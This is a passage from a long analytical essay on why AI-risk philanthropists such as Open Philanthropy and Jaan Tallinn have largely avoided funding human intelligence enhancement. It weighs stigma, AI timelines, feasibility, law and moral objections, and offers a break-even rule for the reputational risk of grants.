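Funders may also have received few good proposals. lukeprog wrote that millions of dollars were available for right-of-centre AI policy, but that years of searching had turned up only a few good enough projects. Enhancement could have a similar shortage, since the Berkeley Genomics Project began only in late 2024. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy's staff would judge projects least accurately where Good Ventures had strong feelings about reputation, because nobody wants to keep disagreeing with the main donor. If so, a programme officer might sincerely consider enhancement unpromising partly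 because of the stigma, and asking the officer would not reveal that influence.

### Time

The most obvious rival explanation is that enhancement would come too late. A child conceived today would need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher. The genetic methods that could produce large gains do not exist yet. Even if scientists developed them within a decade, the first researchers to benefit would start work in the 2050s.

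Many forecasts for AI are far shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The prediction could be wrong, but forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little. For the most part, only AI company leaders had expected too much, and only by a little.

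In *FAQ*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years, but he doubts that anyone should be confident it will. He thinks today's systems get most of their abilities from copying what humans have already worked out. He also expects AI to do little to speed up the most important research, because writing code is not what holds that research back. That expectation is becoming difficult to maintain. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

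His arithmetic is more persuasive. Suppose that AGI has the same chance, h, of arriving in every year, that its arrival would be fatal, and that enhanced people could remove the danger once they were ready. Having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 would then prevent a catastrophe with probability

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰,

which is the chance that AGI would otherwise have arrived during that decade. Benson-Tilsen works this out for annual chances of 5% and 10%. The last row of the table applies the same formula to a much shorter forecast.

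| Annual chance of AGI | Even odds of arrival within | Risk removed by being ready ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 14 years | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | about 7 years | 1 percentage point |
| 20% | about 3 years | 0.01 percentage points |

At a constant 20% annual chance of AGI, the benefit almost vanishes. Many people who expect AGI soon do not think the annual chance is constant. They expect AGI within a few years unless governments stop it or researchers hit a serious obstacle. Suppose someone thinks such a delay has a one-in-ten chance of happening, and that AGI would then have a 2% chance of arriving each year. Having enhancement ready ten years sooner would reduce risk by about 0.8 percentage points, nearly all of it in the cases where the delay happens. A donor's interest in enhancement should therefore depend more on how likely a long halt is than on when AGI seems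 most likely to arrive.

This is also the main reply from other supporters. Rafe Kennedy, the Berkeley Genomics Project donor, wrote on Manifund that a halt would need plans for "winning the peace". *FAQ* compares a halt without such a plan to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. The argument is sound, but a donor could accept it and still spend everything on getting the halt, since slow forms of enhancement are worth little without one. One reader of *New cause area* proposed making AI safe first and then using it to develop enhancement. That order is sensible for anyone who thinks today's researchers can make AI safe, but Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen deny that they can.

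### Whether enhancement would work

A method that worked on adults would avoid most of the delay. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, a LessWrong post, proposes using gene editors in the brain to change many variants associated with lower IQ into versions associated with higher IQ. In a short EA Forum thread, one user asked why Open Philanthropy had not funded it.

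The main reply quoted the proposal, which said that many of the biologists consulted were sceptical, although none could identify a step that definitely wouldn't work. They particularly doubted that anyone could get the editors into the brain or make many edits in the same cell. The commenter took this to mean that the experts thought it probably wouldn't work, and guessed that this was why nobody was funding it. Eugenics didn't come up in the thread, although no participant claimed to speak for a funder.

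Readers of the proposal had similar doubts. One pointed out that scientists had not yet shown they could accurately edit many genes in a living animal, or that editing embryos could make an animal more intelligent. Another commenter on the LessWrong post thought that delivery would have to become at least 100 to 1,000 times more efficient, partly because a chemical that helps viruses enter cells in a dish is unsafe in a living brain. These are good reasons to doubt the whole plan, but weaker reasons to refuse a grant for its first step, which is to make more edits at once in cultured cells. That work could also help to treat diseases such as Alzheimer's.

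Benson-Tilsen largely shares the scepticism about enhancing adults. He would probably leave reprogenetics for an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but without one he expects the adult route to take decades too. Each experiment on an adult brain might take a year or more to yield a result, and researchers cannot use animals to test whether a method raises human-like intelligence. By contrast, he thinks existing genetic data already show which variants to favour in embryos, so the remaining work is mostly stem-cell biology. In *New cause area* he offers to pay an expert chosen by a sceptic to examine his reasoning. He has arranged some checks of this kind but is not fully satisfied with them.

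Doubts about feasibility do not seem to have deterred Open Philanthropy from funding the stem-cell work. In 2019 it recommended $4 million for Mitinori Saitou's research on turning stem cells into eggs. *Kyoto University — Research on Reproductive Biology (Mitinori Saitou)* ranks this research among the most promising that Open Philanthropy's scientists had seen in the field. Lab-grown eggs would be only one part of what Benson-Tilsen envisions, however.

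### Law, private money and cheaper alternatives

American law makes some work on human intelligence enhancement harder. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Since late 2015 its spending bills have also barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Neither rule stops clinics from selling embryo selection or applies to drugs, brain devices or gene editing in adults.

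A private foundation can pay for much of the laboratory research that the government will not. ASRM, the professional society that opposes polygenic screening for now, has a fund for reproductive research that federal agencies avoid for legal reasons or treat as a low priority. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *American Society for Reproductive Medicine Discovery & Innovation Grant* (2026) puts the limit at $750,000 over three years and lists the safety of gene editing in human eggs and sperm as an eligible subject. A donor might still not want to develop a treatment that Americans cannot legally receive. Benson-Tilsen expects the legal obstacles to become manageable as scientists show that the techniques are safe.

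A donor might also think that investors already fund the field well enough. Gameto, which develops fertility treatments from stem cells, has raised $127 million, according to Portfolia's *Gameto's $44M Series C to help redefine reproductive care*. That is more than 30 times the top estimate for Tallinn's enhancement round. Benson-Tilsen replies that important parts of the science remain neglected. In his appeal on Manifund, he says the project could fail if philanthropists have little money to give and no commercially viable route exists. His argument seems right for basic research and ethics, but less so for companies that already have something to sell.

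There are much cheaper ways to raise IQ if that is the only aim. A commenter on *New cause area* thought the Lead Exposure Elimination Project could do it for less than $1 per point. At that price, $4 million would buy at least four million points, spread thinly over very many children. Benson-Tilsen called this a fantastic intervention if the figure was true, but replied that lead can only be removed once and that humanity particularly needs more exceptionally clever people. His reply supports the argument from AI risk, but a donor who mainly wants children to be healthier and more capable should prefer removing lead.

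### Moral objections

Some funders may think that choosing children for their intelligence is wrong, or that a foundation should not promote it. Benson-Tilsen has some sympathy with the second view. He calls pursuing a controversial and risky technology for abstract reasons "a pretty fraught stance to take". In response, he again appeals to his "motivational firewall", and to the benefit to parents who want to reduce their children's risk of disease.

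Moral objections would be hard to distinguish from stigma in a list of grants. A donor who disapproves of embryo selection and one who only fears bad press would both avoid funding it, and both could fund a safe drug. The difference matters to advocates because better publicity might reassure the second donor but would probably not sway the first.

### How the explanations fit the cases

If one of these reasons were decisive, funders' choices should roughly follow the pattern below.

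| Main reason | What funders would support | What they would avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma | Drugs, brain devices and AI tools | Genetic work that openly aims at intelligence |
| Time | Anything that helps adults soon | Embryo selection and editing, however respectable |
| Feasibility | AI tools and basic biology | Adult gene editing, and implants for healthy people |
| Law | Embryo selection and adult methods | Embryo editing for use in America |
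| Private investment | Neglected science and ethics | Established companies |
| Moral objection | Methods that adults choose for themselves | Choosing or changing embryos for intelligence |

AI tools for reasoning have funding, but this does little to distinguish between these explanations, because a donor could support the tools under any of them. The lack of money for embryo selection with AI risk as the stated reason is nearly as uninformative, because embryo selection is slow, stigmatised and morally controversial, and companies already sell a weak version of it.

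The lack of programmes for drugs and brain devices is more informative. It counts against stigma as the main explanation, and also against the idea that enhancement would take too long, because either could help people who are already adults. It is consistent with funders doubting that these methods are feasible or believing that companies will pay for them. Surveys suggest that brain chips for healthy people are unpopular too, so a general fear of looking strange could still explain the lack of device programmes, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the lack of drug programmes.

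Open Philanthropy's support for lab-grown eggs is the case that the usual explanation, stigma, fits least well. It recommended $2.5 million for Katsuhiko Hayashi's work at Kyushu University in 2019 and later another $4 million for Saitou, with monkeys and humans as the next goal. These grants, Saitou's first grant and the three grants from 2022 to 2024 described earlier total about $17.2 million. In its 2019 grant descriptions, Open Philanthropy wrote that the research could eventually reduce heart disease, depression and Alzheimer's disease as well as help infertile people. Extra eggs would most obviously reduce disease by giving parents more embryos to choose from. Open Philanthropy was therefore prepared to hint at embryo selection in public, at least for disease, although it did not mention intelligence. Its later descriptions omit the diseases, perhaps out of caution or just for brevity.

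How much money is missing therefore depends on which grants count as funding for enhancement. Manifold's *Will human intelligence augmentation / embryo selection get $10m+ from EA funders*, a small prediction market, put the chance of more than $10 million between October 2023 and 2030 at 52%. The market's creator counts research towards repeated embryo selection and notes that Open Philanthropy already funds a lot of it. If that research counts, the latest grants to Saitou and Hayashi, the fund's grant to Ovelle and Tallinn's enhancement round would total between $9.2 million and $11.2 million. Most of that would be for work that its funder never described as a way to make people smarter.

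This suggests that stigma has affected how Open Philanthropy describes its grants more than whether it supports the underlying biology. Stigma may also have discouraged grants for embryo selection aimed openly at intelligence, but most of the other factors would have done so too. The egg grants are not evidence against the explanation that enhancement would take too long to matter for AI, because Open Philanthropy made them under its science programme and infertile couples would benefit whatever happens with AI.

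Open Philanthropy's exit from funding the genetics of education fits both Habryka's account of growing concern about reputation and the time explanation. When the funding began in 2016, most experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Forecasts had shortened sharply by the time of the exit grant in January 2024.

Comparing funders tests the stigma explanation better than looking at one funder over time. The Long-Term Future Fund says in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* that it tolerates more bad publicity than most funders and will take on projects that others have abandoned. If stigma were the main obstacle, the fund should have supported enhancement early. But a forum user who searched its published grants found nothing obviously relevant. The fund is small and rarely supports anything outside AI and biosecurity, so it may have had no good applications,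 but its tolerance for controversy was evidently not enough to get enhancement funded.

Tallinn knows the same history and can read the same forecasts as other funders, yet he has offered $2–4 million. So neither the stigma nor the wait for results is an absolute barrier for a donor who controls his own money. It is unclear which of them he discounts. He may not mind the association with eugenics, or he may think the restraints on AI he supports could hold long enough to make slow methods worthwhile. If his round mainly funds genetics, that would suggest he takes the prospect of a long delay in AI seriously. Grants mainly for adult methods would leave open whether he shares other funders' worries about time.

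## When caution is prudent and when it is a bias

Tallinn has offered money for enhancement despite its association with eugenics. Whether other AI-risk funders should follow him depends on how much good a grant would do and how much harm a backlash could cause, and nobody has measured either.

### The case on each side

A cautious funder can argue that genetic enhancement would help, if at all, in several decades, whereas AI-safety groups need legislators' trust now. A scandal would mostly harm evaluators, researchers and campaigners who never agreed to the risk. The lack of recorded harm in Washington doesn't show that the risk is low, because the largest funders have mostly avoided openly funding enhancement, and nobody has seen how a hostile senator would respond to a large grant for genetic selection from AI safety's main donor.

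Supporters of enhancement can reply that staying away has done little to protect these funders' reputations. Gebru and Torres linked Moskovitz to the eugenic tradition anyway, and Sacks attacked him without mentioning eugenics. A funder should therefore count only the hostility that a new grant would add. Today's researchers may also be unable to make AI safe, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. If so, protecting the field's reputation would not justify giving up on the enhanced people who might succeed. Few other donors have the same reason to fund enhancement, so it may not happen without AI-risk funders.

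### A break-even rule

Much of this disagreement is about quantities, so it helps to write them down. A funder should make the grant if

(k − 1)G > p·d·V.

G is the size of the grant. k is the good each dollar would do, as a multiple of the good it would do in the next-best AI-safety project. The funder subtracts 1 because that project would otherwise have received the money. V is the value of the AI-safety work that a backlash could damage, d is the share of it that would be lost, and p is how much the grant raises the chance of a backlash. Both sides are in dollars of ordinary AI-safety funding.

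Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder is considering a $3 million grant that would do twice as much good per dollar as the alternative, so k is 2 and the net gain is $3 million. Suppose also that a backlash would destroy 2% of $500 million worth of AI-safety work, a loss of $10 million. The grant is then worth making if it raises the chance of a backlash by less than 30 percentage points. If a backlash would destroy 10% of the work, the loss is $50 million and the break-even increase falls to 6 percentage points.

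The table keeps the same invented figures for G and V but lets k vary.

| k | Break-even p if a backlash destroys 2% | Break-even p if a backlash destroys 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Never worth funding | Never worth funding |
| 1.5 | 15% | 3% |
| 2 | 30% | 6% |
| 3 | 60% | 12% |
| 5 | Worth funding even if a backlash is certain | 24% |

The right value of k depends on timing and feasibility, which are both disputed. A funder who expects advanced AI within five years, with no halt to its development, will probably put k below 1 for genetic methods and should refuse the grant even if it carried no stigma. If a funder thinks that only enhanced people could solve alignment and that they will have time to grow up, k could be high enough to justify the grant despite almost any scandal.

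The rule makes it harder to justify starting with a small grant. A newspaper could write much the same story about a $300,000 grant as about a $3 million one. If the possible loss stays at $10 million and k is 2, the smaller grant breaks even at a 3% chance of a backlash. A small grant is therefore worth making only if it is much less likely than a large one to cause a backlash.

The rule also treats a 10% chance of losing $10 million as no worse than losing $1 million for certain. Paul Brest and Mark Wolfson defended this kind of reasoning in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2020. People sensibly avoid risk with their own savings, because losing most of their money would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help. But the fourth life a charity saves matters as much as the first, so an even chance of saving four lives is better than saving one for certain. This reasoning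 seems right for most grants, but it would mislead an AI-risk funder if everything depended on one close vote in Congress. A small loss of goodwill could then do far more damage than the small percentage suggests, and the funder would have to allow for that in d.

### How far a scandal spreads

So far the funder has counted the whole loss. Suppose instead that only $2 million of the $10 million loss falls on the funder, and the rest spills over onto organisations that had no say. A funder that counts only its own loss would make the grant even if a backlash were certain, because the $3 million gain it expects exceeds its $2 million loss. Counting everyone's losses, the result would be $7 million worse than if it had refused.

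Research on charity scandals gives some idea of how large the spillover might be. *Spillovers in the Charitable Market* (Xu, 2022) used media coverage to identify charities whose reputations had suffered badly, and the wording of mission statements to find similar charities. Donations to the similar charities rose, apparently because donors switched to them. Sight Magazine reported that the share of Britons with high confidence in charities fell from 60% to 54% when the aid agency Oxfam faced a sexual misconduct scandal in 2018. The researchers had expected a steeper fall, but the scandal mainly affected aid agencies, which people already trusted less than other charities. In Australia, Devpolicy found a difference of only a fifth of a point on an 11-point scale of trust in such organisations, small enough to be due to chance.

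Other evidence is less reassuring. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor Anger at Sexual Harassment Hurts Charities Even Where Abuse Didn’t Happen* quotes an author of a report on donors' reactions as saying that the anger affects the charity, its cause and then the wider sector.

These scandals involved misconduct, and the researchers measured the reactions of donors and the public, so the findings are only a rough guide to how a legislator would react to an enhancement grant. Still, the British result suggests that the danger is greatest for organisations close to the one involved in the scandal. An AI evaluator that shares a donor with an embryo-editing project is much closer to that project than a bed-net charity is.

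### When the most optimistic funder decides

A funder can cause this kind of harm without being selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can act alone. (Bostrom is the philosopher whose old email caused the scandal in 2023.) Each person estimates the value of the action with some error, so a harmful action goes ahead if even one of them overestimates its value enough. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some because he thought a few could do little harm, and they became a major pest.

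If each of N funders has a chance q of mistaking a harmful grant for a good one, the chance that at least one of them makes it is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

Suppose the grant's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the funders' errors. A single funder would wrongly approve it about 16% of the time. If four funders judge independently, the chance that at least one approves it is about 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend requiring a larger margin before acting alone. In one version of their model with four people, each should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. An AI-risk funder should probably decline a grant that barely passes the break-even rule if several other well-informed funders have declined it.

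The other funders' inaction is weaker evidence than it seems. Some may never have received a proposal, and those who assessed one may have relied on the same forecasts and advisers, so three refusals could provide little more evidence than one.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one person can block a decision, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Suppose five people at a foundation must all approve a grant whose true value is one standard deviation above zero. Each would approve it about 84% of the time, but all five would approve it only about 42% of the time. A foundation that needs every senior person to be comfortable with a grant will therefore reject many good ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the opposite weakness, because one enthusiastic recommender can get a grant funded.

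Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their reasoning or agree to follow a majority vote. They cite the American microbiologists who paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until they could discuss its safety, and agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. AI-risk funders could consult one another on a smaller scale before announcing an enhancement programme, and would need to include the groups that a backlash might hurt. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote only among people able to act can be skewed, because those who thought the action unwise may never have acquired the means to do it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund welcomed feedback on its announcement, especially from applicants and potential recommenders, who probably like the idea more than the fund's AI-safety grantees do.

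Deferring to the majority can also do harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, but they also accept that more conformity would make things worse in a group that is already too reluctant to act. So the advice to hold back is good only if AI-risk funders are not already too cautious.

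### Why funders may be too cautious

The simplest reason to suspect that funders are too cautious is that people get blamed for scandals but rarely for missed opportunities. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Understanding Risk Tolerance in Grantmaking* describes a survey that asked 70 staff at a large American foundation about two imaginary programme officers. One had dropped a grantee that later succeeded and switched to one that failed. The other had stayed with a grantee that failed and passed up one that succeeded. The results were equally bad, but the staff thought, by a wide margin, that the officer who had switched would feel more regret.

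The difference is probably larger for enhancement. If a grant led to headlines about eugenics, colleagues could name the officer who recommended it, but nobody could identify the discoveries that a refused grant would have produced.

Such fears can affect decisions even when people know of a better option. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, asked 950 managers in a German public administration how often they had protected themselves by knowingly passing over the option that was best for the organisation. On average, they said they had done so in 2.5 of their ten most important decisions of the past year, and 17% had in at least half. This was more common in teams that looked for someone to blame when things went wrong. Foundations may have a similar problem. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says*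 reports that 34% of 119 foundation chief executives felt pressure from their boards to withhold information about failures.

However, the foundation staff in the American survey were somewhat more willing to take risks with grants than in their personal decisions, and they may have favoured long shots more than the odds justified. Fear of blame also explains employees' behaviour better than donors'. It fits Habryka's account of caution among Open Philanthropy's staff, but nobody could dismiss Moskovitz for a bad grant.

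Funders may also misjudge what other people privately think. Social pressure can lead people to express preferences they do not hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification" (Econlib, *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). If enough people do this, everyone can overestimate how many others disapprove. A programme officer with no objection to enhancement might keep quiet because colleagues seem hostile, while the colleagues keep quiet for the same reason. In a survey reported in *Philanthropy Claims to Be a Dynamic Sector. Why Isn't It?*, about 30% of respondents said that philanthropy had a lot of groupthink and that people were afraid to say what they thought, while only about 15% saw a lot of candid debate.

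Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, found a similar pattern on an even more sensitive subject. They asked 470 professors how much they feared various consequences if they openly shared their views on ten taboo claims, including one about race, genes and intelligence. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average fear was 64 for attacks on social media and 55 for ostracism. Their support for punishing others was much lower. When a scholar offered a genetic or evolutionary explanation of racial or gender gaps, average support was 15 for ostracising the scholar and 11 for shaming them on social media.

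The fear could still be reasonable, since a few hostile people can do a lot of damage. Clark and colleagues did not test whether the professors misjudged their peers, and only about one in ten of those invited took part. Geoffrey Miller, one of the co-authors, is comfortable with modest genetic selection. Support for removing such a scholar from a leadership position averaged 25, higher than for any other penalty. Stephen Hsu lost such a position. A funder worried about its partners could learn more by asking them privately than by guessing from public arguments.

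Caution can also make the association between enhancement and race science more accurate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten donors are interested in enhancement and two don't mind race science. If six of the other eight leave to protect their reputations, those two become half of the remaining donors. They then have more influence over whom the field invites and hires, which gives the next careful donor a better reason to stay away. The Pioneer Fund's role in research on race and intelligence is probably an example, and the Lighthaven guest list is a weaker one. A careful funder who joins and sets conditions could reverse the process and make it safer for others to follow.

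None of this proves that AI-risk funders are too cautious overall, since a funder who ignores spillover will take too many risks. But a funder can check its reasoning by having staff write down p, d and k separately before they discuss a grant. If they settle on 5%, 2% and 2 in the earlier example, the expected loss is $500,000 against a gain of $3 million. Fear of a backlash would not then justify refusing the grant, though other reasons might.

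### The middle courses

Funders have options short of a large open programme or complete avoidance. The one that best separates enhancement from AI safety is to leave it to a donor who doesn't fund AI safety, so that a scandal would have little connection to AI safety. This works only if outsiders see the donors as separate. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that having FTX as another large funder had not protected his reputation, because people treated him as one more follower of Bankman-Fried. Tallinn's enhancement round is even less separate, because he is also a main donor to AI safety. A foundation that declines a proposal can still help by passing it on. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that it may share their applications with other funders.

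Funders could also begin with ethics and safety research. Studies of whether editing damages embryos, or of how children born after selection fare, would be useful even to people who want to ban the technology. These grants are the best way to start small because they are unlikely to cause a scandal. But they would not make anyone smarter by themselves, and critics may suspect that the funder has already decided to go further. A funder could answer that suspicion by including opponents in the research and agreeing in advance to publish whatever they conclude.

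Drugs, devices and AI tools avoid much of the stigma but may also do less good. In the example with the $10 million loss, a software grant with a k of 1.2 and no risk of a backlash would gain $600,000. The genetic grant would gain $3 million minus the expected loss, so it is still better unless it adds more than a 24% chance of a backlash. A funder who thinks the two routes would do about the same amount of good should choose software.

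A funder could also pay for genetics research with the stated aim of preventing disease. This is honest if the funder would pay for the same research even without any possible effect on intelligence. Open Philanthropy's grants for lab-grown eggs seem to pass that test. A funder whose only real reason was AI risk would be open to the charge of deception that Fyodor Urnov makes against the embryo-editing companies.

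This problem is worse with secret grants or grants through intermediaries. These might be less likely to be noticed, but a journalist who found out could report a cover-up as well as an enhancement grant. If secrecy halves the chance of a backlash, it helps only if it less than doubles the damage. Habryka usually wants funders to be bolder, but he objected to putting layers between donors and projects they would rather not be linked to, because of the "large negative externalities and loss of trust". Being found out would be particularly embarrassing for AI-safety groups, since they ask AI companies to be open about what they are doing.

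A funder that decides against enhancement could at least explain why. In the forum discussion of Good Ventures' withdrawal, one reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would comment on the grants it would otherwise have recommended, since other donors might want to make them. An explanation would also help advocates decide whether to work on the science, the safeguards or the publicity. But Moskovitz thought people would use extra information to attack him, and wrote that the attitude in the movement was "give an inch, fight a mile". A short general statement would avoid some of that. A funder could say it considers genetic enhancement too slow, or too risky for its partners, without discussing any applicant or inviting an argument about every grant.

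### Whether enhancement is wrong in itself

The break-even rule cannot settle whether it is right to choose children for their intelligence. In 1910 Mary Harriman would have had little reason to fear a backlash from paying for the Eugenics Record Office, but it was still wrong to pay for it. Unpopularity doesn't prove that something is wrong either, since most Americans once objected to IVF and few do now.

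A funder should therefore answer the moral question separately from the reputational one. It might conclude that selecting embryos for intelligence treats disabled people as less valuable, or that nobody should discard embryos for this reason. If so, a low chance of bad press wouldn't justify the grant. It might instead decide that parents may make such choices but that a foundation shouldn't encourage them for the sake of AI safety. That would rule out some grants but still allow research on safety or infertility. Only a funder that sees no decisive moral objection needs to weigh the benefits against the reputational risk.

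Funders who object on moral grounds should say so instead of citing reputation, since better publicity would not change their minds.
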